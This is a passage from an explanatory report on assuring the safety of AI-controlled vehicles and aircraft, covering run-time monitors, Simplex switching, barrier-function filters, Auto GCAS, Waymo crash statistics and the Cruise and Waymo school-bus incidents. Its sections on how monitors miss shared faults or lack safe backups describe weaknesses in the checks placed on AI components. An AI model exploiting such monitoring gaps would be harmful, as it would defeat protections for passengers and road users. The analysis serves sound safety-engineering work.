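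2. A program finds the lowest probability of meeting the safety requirement that any permitted choices and probabilities could produce. This is 1 − β.
3. The engineers collect new data in the new environment. For each tile, they start from a belief that treats all patterns of estimates as equally likely and update it with the new counts. They then draw many plausible sets of probabilities from the updated belief. The share that falls inside the model's intervals is 1 − γ, the degree of belief that the model covers the new environment in that tile.

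The result is a nested guarantee:

Pr over beliefs about the environment [ Pr over runs [requirement met] ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that the model covers the new environment, and the proof gives at least a 98% chance of a safe run whenever it does. In the worst case, every run is unsafe if the model does not cover the environment. The overall probability that the next run is safe is then at least

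0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.931, or 93.1%.

The combined figure is less useful for a whole fleet. The 2% limit on each run's chance of failure is guaranteed only if the model covers the environment. Otherwise, the guarantee applies to none of the runs, and a thousand cars could share the same fault.

It is also hard to justify a figure such as 95% for the whole environment. Peper and colleagues summarise the tiles by their median belief, because a few tiles with little data would make the minimum misleadingly low. But the proof is valid only if the intervals hold in every tile that affects the result. If each of the 576 tiles in one of their models had an independent 99% chance of being covered, the chance of covering them all would be only 0.3%. The median is therefore useful as a warning signal, but it can't replace the 95% in the calculation.

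Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the synthetic task, a point had to reach a target whose position it could estimate only with random error. In four data sets from the original environment, every run succeeded, and the median belief was between 65% and 78%. The success rate guaranteed under the model was only 58%, because the model's wide intervals allowed for much worse behaviour than occurred. In ten environments with an added constant error of 2.45 to 3 units, success fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the belief was zero every time.

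The separation is clear, but the changes were large. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need help, because they could not classify the resulting environments as inside or outside the model.

The other task was mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from noisy simulated images. The proof gave a 99.91% chance of reaching the top, but the car started near the top and at close to maximum speed. The data for the third step had the same level of noise as the original data, so this task did not test a changed environment. Both models had only two state variables, and Peper and colleagues name model size as the method's main limitation.

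### Checking assumptions during operation

Conditions can change after the last validation test, so engineers also build monitors that check assumptions while the machine operates. Some assumptions are easy to monitor, such as one in a safety proof described by Li and colleagues, which holds if no more than k of any m consecutive sensor readings are missing. If m is 5 and k is 1, the monitor tracks the last five readings and raises an alarm if two are missing.

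Other assumptions need indirect evidence. A car cannot measure its maximum braking without braking hard, so a monitor might estimate tyre grip from small differences in wheel speed. It might check the range sensor against a second sensor, although fog could cause errors in both. Such monitors can give only a degree of confidence, and the uncertainty adds up across assumptions. If a proof needs four assumptions and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

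A monitor can also miss a condition that nobody listed. Suppose the designers of the braking car check the assumption "the brakes achieve at least 6 m/s²" by monitoring brake wear and tyre grip, but do not list the assumption that the road is level. The car then drives down a hill that drops 8 m in every 100 m, and gravity reduces its braking from 6 to about 5.2 m/s². No monitor raises an alarm, because the brakes are new, the tyres grip, the range reading is correct and the obstacle is stationary. If the car orders the stop 26.25 m from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 5.4 m/s.

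A more general monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the car slows less than the model predicts, at least one assumption is false, even if nobody has named it. On the hill, this check would have raised an alarm soon after braking began, too late for a car with no margin left. It might have helped if the car had braked gently earlier, higher up the hill. A check for unfamiliar camera images would probably not have helped, because a sloping road can look ordinary.

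### Simulated patients in place of animal trials

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin delivery algorithms for type 1 diabetes. In closed-loop delivery, a sensor measures glucose under the skin, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death.

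The simulator contained 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. The same equations described how glucose and insulin moved through each patient's body, but quantities such as insulin sensitivity varied between patients. The simulator also reproduced the errors of glucose sensors and the limits of pumps, so an algorithm had to control the whole loop of sensor, pump and patient.

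The case for accepting the simulator rested on human data. Its equations came from a study of 204 people without diabetes, in which researchers used chemical tracers to follow the glucose from a meal. The developers then adapted the equations to type 1 diabetes. They compared the virtual patients with real ones on how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose, on the glucose records of children with diabetes, and on the records of adults in whom doctors had deliberately induced low glucose. Animals process glucose differently from people, and a small animal trial cannot represent the variation among patients.

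The simulator was also meant only to screen out unsafe algorithms before supervised trials in people, which remained necessary. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues, who developed it, warned in 2009 that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. For instance, the 2008 version did not represent changes in a person's insulin sensitivity over the day, which later versions added. A clinical trial would reveal this kind of error while medical staff were present. A simulator that replaced clinical trials would need much stronger evidence.

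### An international specification for driving simulators

On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a general procedure for assessing whether driving simulators match the real system (ISO, 2026). A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (WMG, University of Warwick, 2023) had recommended such a process for vehicles on land, at sea and in the air.

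The document sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a virtual test environment, the complete set-up in which developers test a driving system. It covers open-loop and closed-loop configurations. In a draft-stage summary, ISO said the document might extend to set-ups with real hardware or a real vehicle in the loop.

Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of qualification, which cover how well the simulation environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. The last level matters because a simulator can be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another. The small-car experiments, for example, would provide much stronger support for using that simulator to screen for problems with low image resolution than for problems with brightness.

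The specification does not cover the validation of individual models, such as models of a sensor or the vehicle's motion, so a developer must look elsewhere for evidence on whether simulated tyres behave correctly on a wet road. The specification also excludes the performance of the driving system, so a simulation environment can be fully qualified even if the car fails every test run in it.

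## Monitors that enforce the envelope during operation

A neural network can still give a dangerous command after it has passed every test. Run-time assurance therefore adds a monitor that switches control to a trusted backup before the system leaves its envelope. The assumption monitors described so far only raise an alarm.

Run-time assurance lets engineers verify the monitor, the switching rule and the backup instead of proving that the network always gives safe commands. These parts can be simple enough for proof methods that fail on large networks. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers this approach for aircraft functions that developers cannot certify by conventional methods. The standard is also meant to let developers update such a function later with little change to the certification.

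### The Simplex architecture

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in 1998. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller (here the AI component), a simpler backup controller and a monitor that switches control between the two. Zheng and colleagues propose the same arrangement for machines that use large language and vision models.

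The monitor has to hand over while the backup can still keep the system inside the envelope. Call a state recoverable if the backup, starting from it, would keep the system inside the envelope from then on. The monitor checks the state at regular intervals, and the AI component could do anything physically possible before the next check. The switching rule is therefore:

the AI component keeps control only if every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable.

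If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it safe. The monitor lets the AI component continue only if the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over while the system is still in a recoverable state. This guarantee holds for any network because it depends only on the physical limits on what a command can do.

For the braking car, the backup is an emergency stop, and a state is recoverable if d ≥ 0.5v + v²/12. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and can cut the throttle at once, and the car cannot accelerate at more than 2 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car could travel 1.51 m before the next check and reach 15.2 m/s, from which it needs 26.85 m to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger the emergency stop if the gap is less than 1.51 + 26.85 = 28.36 m, which is 2.1 m more than the stopping distance at 15 m/s.

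Few systems have such a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, do for a fighter aircraft. If h is the margin to the edge of the envelope, they calculate

h_I = min{ h_b after T seconds, lowest h during those T seconds }.

The function h_b is nonnegative in states where the backup can safely remain indefinitely, such as after a completed turn away from a boundary. When h_I is nonnegative, the backup could still take over safely now.

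The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it returned control as soon as the gap exceeded 28.36 m, control might switch back and forth several times a second. ASTM advises designers to prevent this "chattering", which they could do by requiring a larger gap for the return than for the handover.

### Filters that change the command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the AI component's command completely. A control barrier function filter changes it only as much as safety requires. It uses the same kind of function h as a barrier certificate, but to correct commands during operation. At each moment, the filter finds the command u that is

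closest to the AI component's command, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α limits how fast the system may use up its margin h. The margin may fall quickly when it is large, but it must not fall any further once it reaches zero, so the system stays inside the envelope.

For the braking car, ignoring the brake delay, h = d − v²/(2b). If a is the commanded acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

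a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table shows the result at 15 m/s with b = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, when the AI component commands an acceleration of 1 m/s².

| Gap | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.75 m | 60 m | 6 m/s² | 1 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 48.75 m | 30 m | 0 | 0 |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

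The car brakes gently at first and harder as the margin shrinks. Doubling α would let it hold its speed until the margin was 15 m, but it would then have to brake more sharply. The guarantee still depends on the model: on a wet road, the brakes cannot deliver the 6 m/s² in the last row.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies similar reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in 2017 as a set of rules that a program can check while a car drives. The rule for following another car in the same direction sets a minimum gap of

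d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The front car may brake at up to b_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and must then brake at b_min or more.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 10 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 m during its response time and reaches 16 m/s, then needs 21.33 m to stop. The front car stops in 11.25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 7.75 + 21.33 − 11.25 = 17.8 m. When the gap falls below this, the rear car must begin the response the formula describes.

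The full set of rules makes several assumptions about other people:

- a driver ahead brakes no harder than b_max
- other drivers who are obliged to give way or brake do so within a stated response time and at a stated minimum rate
- a driver alongside does not swerve faster than a stated limit
- a pedestrian or car emerging from a hidden area moves no faster than a stated speed.

Under the rules, a car with the right of way must still brake, if it can, for someone who fails to yield, for example by running a red light.

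If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. With real drivers, the aim is only that the automated car does not cause a crash. The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumed values. If the front car could stop instantly, as it might by hitting a lorry, the gap would rise from 17.8 to 29.1 m. A car that always kept the longer gap would be safer from that accident, but other drivers would often cut in front of it.

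### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The monitor with the longest operating record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors human pilots. It takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. The US Air Force began installing it in September 2014. According to Air Force Magazine, six earlier warning systems had not changed the accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early.

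Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, Auto GCAS locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path is about to touch the profile, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. This trigger is the Simplex switching condition, and the pull-up is the backup.

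The designers ranked their goals as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot and avoiding collisions, in that order. To find out how late the system could act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, generally with about 1.5 seconds to spare. The designers therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained, so that it would rarely interrupt a pilot who was in control. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

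In one save described by Fighter Sweep, an instructor called three times for a student to recover from a steep dive before the system pulled the aircraft up from 8,760 feet at 652 knots. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, credits the system with 12 saves and 13 pilots' lives. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of such accidents, but this figure is less certain because it appears to come from an analysis of past crashes.

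Military versions of the automatic ground collision avoidance system have to keep nuisance activations rare, but some still occur. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) attributes them to technical limits and the demands of combat missions. The paper's team included people who had developed and tested the system on the F-16.

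The saves show that a monitor can protect an aircraft without predicting or understanding its controller's behaviour. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as an example for this reason, treating the pilot as the unverified component. But ground collision avoidance is an unusually easy case, because the terrain is fixed, engineers can map it in advance, and a fighter can almost always pull up. Pilots also seldom fly at the ground by mistake, while a faulty network might do so far more often, giving the monitor more chances to fail.

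A monitor can also change the behaviour of the pilot or system it protects. Auto GCAS displays two arrows that move together as it gets closer to activating, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground. A network trained with its monitor switched on could similarly learn to rely on the monitor's interventions.

The method is harder to apply to light aircraft, whose autopilots usually command less than 2 g. LeClair and colleagues report 53 flights of an experimental version, totaling 61.3 hours. It avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Even if no unsafe activations had occurred, 61.3 hours of flight would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once in 20 hours.

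### Flights with the X-62A and learned controllers

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues used it to test a filter called Guardrails, which blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I)).

λ rises from almost zero far from the edge of the envelope, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup, a level 180-degree turn, takes over completely. The constant β sets how close to the edge this transition happens. Blending needs much less computation than a standard barrier function filter, but it does not find the smallest safe change.

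Over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position, including a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary the aircraft was not to cross. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

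These flights are good evidence that such a filter works on a fast, full-size aircraft, but a human was at the controls throughout. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, including in live air-to-air engagements, but the paper does not describe a test of run-time assurance. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a learned controller with a barrier function filter, but only in simulation, on a detailed model of the X-62A.

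Tests on small drones provide more direct evidence. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones as stand-ins for spacecraft. Neural networks trained by trial and error flew an inspection task while run-time assurance enforced limits on position and speed. However, a slow-moving drone can usually stop and hover, so its backup is much simpler than an aeroplane's.

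### Monitoring a camera-based landing system

A monitor can also check the AI component's perception. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image. The network estimates two image coordinates for each corner, along with the uncertainty of each coordinate. A second program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these coordinates and the known dimensions of the runway.

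Four corners give eight coordinates, but position and orientation involve only six unknowns. The two spare measurements allow a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation. The monitor calculates where the corners should appear from the estimated position and compares this with where the network placed them. It divides each difference by the network's stated uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up, after a correction for the fitting. If the network's errors match its stated uncertainties, the total S follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

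Pr(S > t) = e^(−t/2).

A threshold of 9.2 would therefore give a false alarm on 1% of normal images. At 30 images a second, that is about one false alarm every three seconds, so a practical system would need a higher threshold or would need to require several alarms in a row before responding.

The average error was 0.50 to 0.80 pixels across three networks. With a conventional output stage, the same networks had errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels. The images were cropped and sometimes shrunk, so a pixel does not correspond to a fixed distance on the ground. The stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the true errors were 20% larger than stated, the threshold of 9.2 would give false alarms on about 4% of images instead of 1%.

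To test the monitor, the researchers reproduced an error they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No possible aircraft position fits such a picture, and the totals for these faulty cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases. A much smaller error would be harder to detect, and the researchers report results only for this size.

When the total exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the whole set of measurements and raises an alert. Valentin and colleagues do not describe what the aircraft does next. A complete run-time assurance system would also need a backup, such as another navigation source or an automatic climb away from the runway.

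### When the monitor and the AI component share a fault

A monitor that relies on the same faulty perception as the AI component may fail to detect danger. If the braking car's monitor uses the range sensor that reads 10% too far, it may not hand control to the backup until the true gap has shrunk to about 24.3 m. The car then hits the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s, even though the monitor, the switching rule and the backup all work as designed.

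The landing monitor has a related weakness. If all four corners shift in the same direction by the same amount, they may fit a slightly different aircraft position almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated.

As with the obstacle detectors on the freight trains, even a small proportion of shared faults can account for most of the risk. If 1% of the AI component's dangerous errors come from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, the monitor will miss at least that 1%, however reliable it is otherwise.

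Designers usually give the monitor information that is independent of the AI component. Auto GCAS uses a stored map and navigation data, so it does not have to recognise a mountain in an image. F3269 requires designers to check that data are valid and consistent before the monitor uses them, and allows several monitors with different methods and inputs. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and backup must also meet the assurance level that the AI component's task would require.

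This reply is convincing when a simple measurement can define the danger, such as height above mapped ground. It is weaker in city traffic, where the monitor must detect whether a pedestrian is ahead. A radar or laser scanner can help, but its software may also need a neural network to tell a person from a bush, and heavy rain can degrade several sensors at once.

### When no safe backup exists

A car can usually stop, but stopping in a fast motorway lane can cause a rear-end collision, and some fallback manoeuvres on public roads have caused harm. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, and even the F-16's pull-up could take it into the path of another aircraft. Air Force Magazine describes a separate system for avoiding other aircraft, with nine possible manoeuvres, and work to combine it with the pull-up system so that neither causes the accident the other is meant to prevent.

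F3269 deals with this problem by restricting where the system may operate. The designer works out the states in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which at least one backup can keep the system safe. The permitted region is the overlap:

coverage = (states covered by a monitor) ∩ (states covered by a backup).

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers must fill any gap with a new monitor or backup, or rule out operation there. This rule is sound, but designers cannot add a backup where physics or traffic allows none. The standard also leaves it to the designer to show that a backup works throughout its region. This requires the proofs, tests and modelling assumptions that the AI component would have needed, though for a simpler controller.

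### The cost of stepping in early

A monitor that allows for every uncertainty will sometimes interrupt a system that is in no danger. Guardrails began to intervene relatively far above its altitude floor, and a car that allows for both a wet road and a faulty sensor when braking will stop earlier than it needs to on most days.

Interruptions can also disrupt the AI component. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examined learned drone controllers that had to resume a flight after a safety override. With one kind of override, an ordinary controller failed about 47% of the missions it would otherwise have completed, compared with 24% to 38% for controllers designed to allow for interruptions.

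A safety filter can also improve performance, because a crash ends the mission. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed 7 of 36 attempts at one mission without a safety filter and 19 of 36 with one. The controller was poor, so the filter had many failures to prevent. A controller that rarely fails has less to gain and can still lose time to false alarms.

In its standard, ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and choose the switching threshold accordingly. Better sensors and stronger backups, such as the F-16's 5-g pull-up, allow a later threshold. ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed AI component. Frequent interventions would be a sign of poor design, even if the system never left its envelope.

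## Crash records and incident investigations

Once cars drive themselves on public roads, engineers can check their predictions against what happens. Operators compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, and investigators reconstruct individual incidents.

### The road-miles calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated cars must drive to show that they are at least as safe as people. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show this with 95% confidence is

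n = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

A fleet can be compared with human drivers much sooner on injuries than on deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough evidence that a fleet's rate is no higher. Most fleets will have an injury before then, but they can measure their injury rate instead. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At human rates, a fleet would have that many injuries in 125 million miles and that many deaths in 8.8 billion.

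However, the injury rate measures the risk of death only indirectly. A fleet could avoid most minor crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, because they are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact.

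| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, these figures do not show whether the fleet has met Kalra and Paddock's condition of no deaths.

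Much of the reduction comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians (93 expected) and 9 with cyclists (65 expected). The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so these 88 include any in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

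The newest figures are Waymo's own, but the method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The latest of those papers, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. The newest reductions are almost the same, at 93% and 96%, over nearly five times as many miles.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check, using crashes of driverless vehicles reported by all companies in the US from 2021 to 2024. It compares only the mix of crash types with that of human drivers, so it needs no mileage data but cannot estimate crash rates. If one type of crash falls faster than the total, it should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The paper's results agree with the large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

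### Matching roads and reporting rules

Human crash rates vary greatly between cities, with benchmarks of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore bases its benchmarks on police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

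The comparison with human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the 1.9 rate would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

Reporting rules also differ. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, requires Waymo to report even minor crashes, whereas an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82% with it. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

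Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also omit vehicles that were not hit. This makes the comparison with police data fairer, but it excludes any crash that a Waymo car causes without being touched, for example by stopping where other drivers have to swerve around it.

### Objections and replies

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, that NHTSA can investigate gaps, and that anyone can download the data and reproduce the results. This is a good answer to the suspicion that crashes are missing, but the comparison still leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

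Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo argues that the average is the right basis for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a stricter test, which used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles to compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven vehicles that have modern driver assistance. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re made this comparison with Waymo, so it is not fully independent, but gaps in police reporting cannot explain the result.

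Neither reply helps with freeways. The human benchmark excludes them, so the comparison cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than people there.

### New software and new cities

A crash record combines miles driven by many versions of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion among safety researchers, one contributor agrees with the engineer Philip Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change. The contributor still considers the mileage calculation a useful check, because a claim that fails even when all the miles are counted must be too optimistic.

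In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles a month. At its average rate, the fleet would have about 11 injury crashes a month, so the company would probably notice within a month or two if a new version doubled the rate. Serious crashes happen only about once every five months. Even if a new version made them ten times as frequent, there would be a 16% chance of a month without one.

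Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, one of its newer cities, without a serious-injury crash, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. None of the five cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about winter driving.

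The percentages also transfer poorly between cities. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, but Waymo's rates are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The reductions differ mostly because human drivers have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

### From rates to causes

A crash rate shows how often harm occurs but not why. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In the crash record, this is one pedestrian injury, in a category where Waymo does far better than human drivers. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

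Investigators can find out how a failure happened, but they cannot tell from a handful of cases how common it is. The number of reports also depends on the monitoring in place, since a school bus with cameras on its stop arms will record violations that other buses miss.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise (2024) filed the results of its outside investigation with a California regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the material into a timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

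| Time from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead; the car is doing 18.4 mph and does not brake |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
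| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath |
| 8.8 s | It comes to its final stop |

Exponent found that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. By the formula from the braking example, stopping within 21.5 feet from that speed takes a deceleration of 5.2 m/s² with no delay, or about 8.3 m/s² with a 0.3 s delay. Braking that hard is possible on a dry road.

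The perturbation was a pedestrian pushed into the lane by another vehicle. The software compared each road user's predicted path with the car's own, and its planning relied on the false assumption that other road users would not hit each other.

The second failure was in the backup, which Cruise had designed to pull the car over after some collisions, on the assumption that the side of the road is safer than the middle. With a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still. The software did not detect that the person was there because it had lost track of the pedestrian and misjudged the impact. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

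A general monitor for abnormal motion limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel spin, and the software responded by bringing the car to a gradual stop, although it never identified the cause. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent identified no hardware or software malfunction, so checking each part against its specification might not have helped. The investigators did not examine Cruise's safety engineering, so any judgement about missed tests is an inference. A search that ends each simulated run at the first collision could not have reached the pullover. A longer run might have exposed the fault if it included a person under the car and a requirement that the car stay still after possible contact with someone. The simulator would also need to represent the areas close to the car that its body hides from the sensors. A track test with a dummy would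 avoid the need to simulate those areas.

The crash would have been hard to predict from Cruise's earlier mileage, because it was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, an average driver would be expected to have about 1.7 pedestrian injury crashes in five million miles, with an 18% chance of having none.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

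In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, lists 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

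The safety envelope required the car to stay still until the bus had finished loading. The car violated this requirement without any unusual perturbation. The false assumption was that changing the prediction software would not affect the car's behaviour around school buses.

The new predictor could easily have passed a component test, since it may have been more accurate on average than the old one. A closed-loop simulation of school-bus encounters, repeated for every new release, would have been more likely to reveal the fault. The recall report does not identify a missed test, but the first known violation came within days of wide deployment, so the fault was probably common enough to appear in a modest number of simulated runs.

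Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said the fix was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service near schools. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed.

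At least one of them had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The system wrongly assumed that the assistant's answer would be correct. Simulating the driving software with perfect assistance could not have revealed the error, but a trial with real assistants and recorded bus encounters might have. This too is an inference, as the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

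Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was loading. If human drivers pass loading buses often enough, Waymo's rate of violations could be lower than theirs even though its system has a fault that engineers can fix.

### Closed freeway lanes

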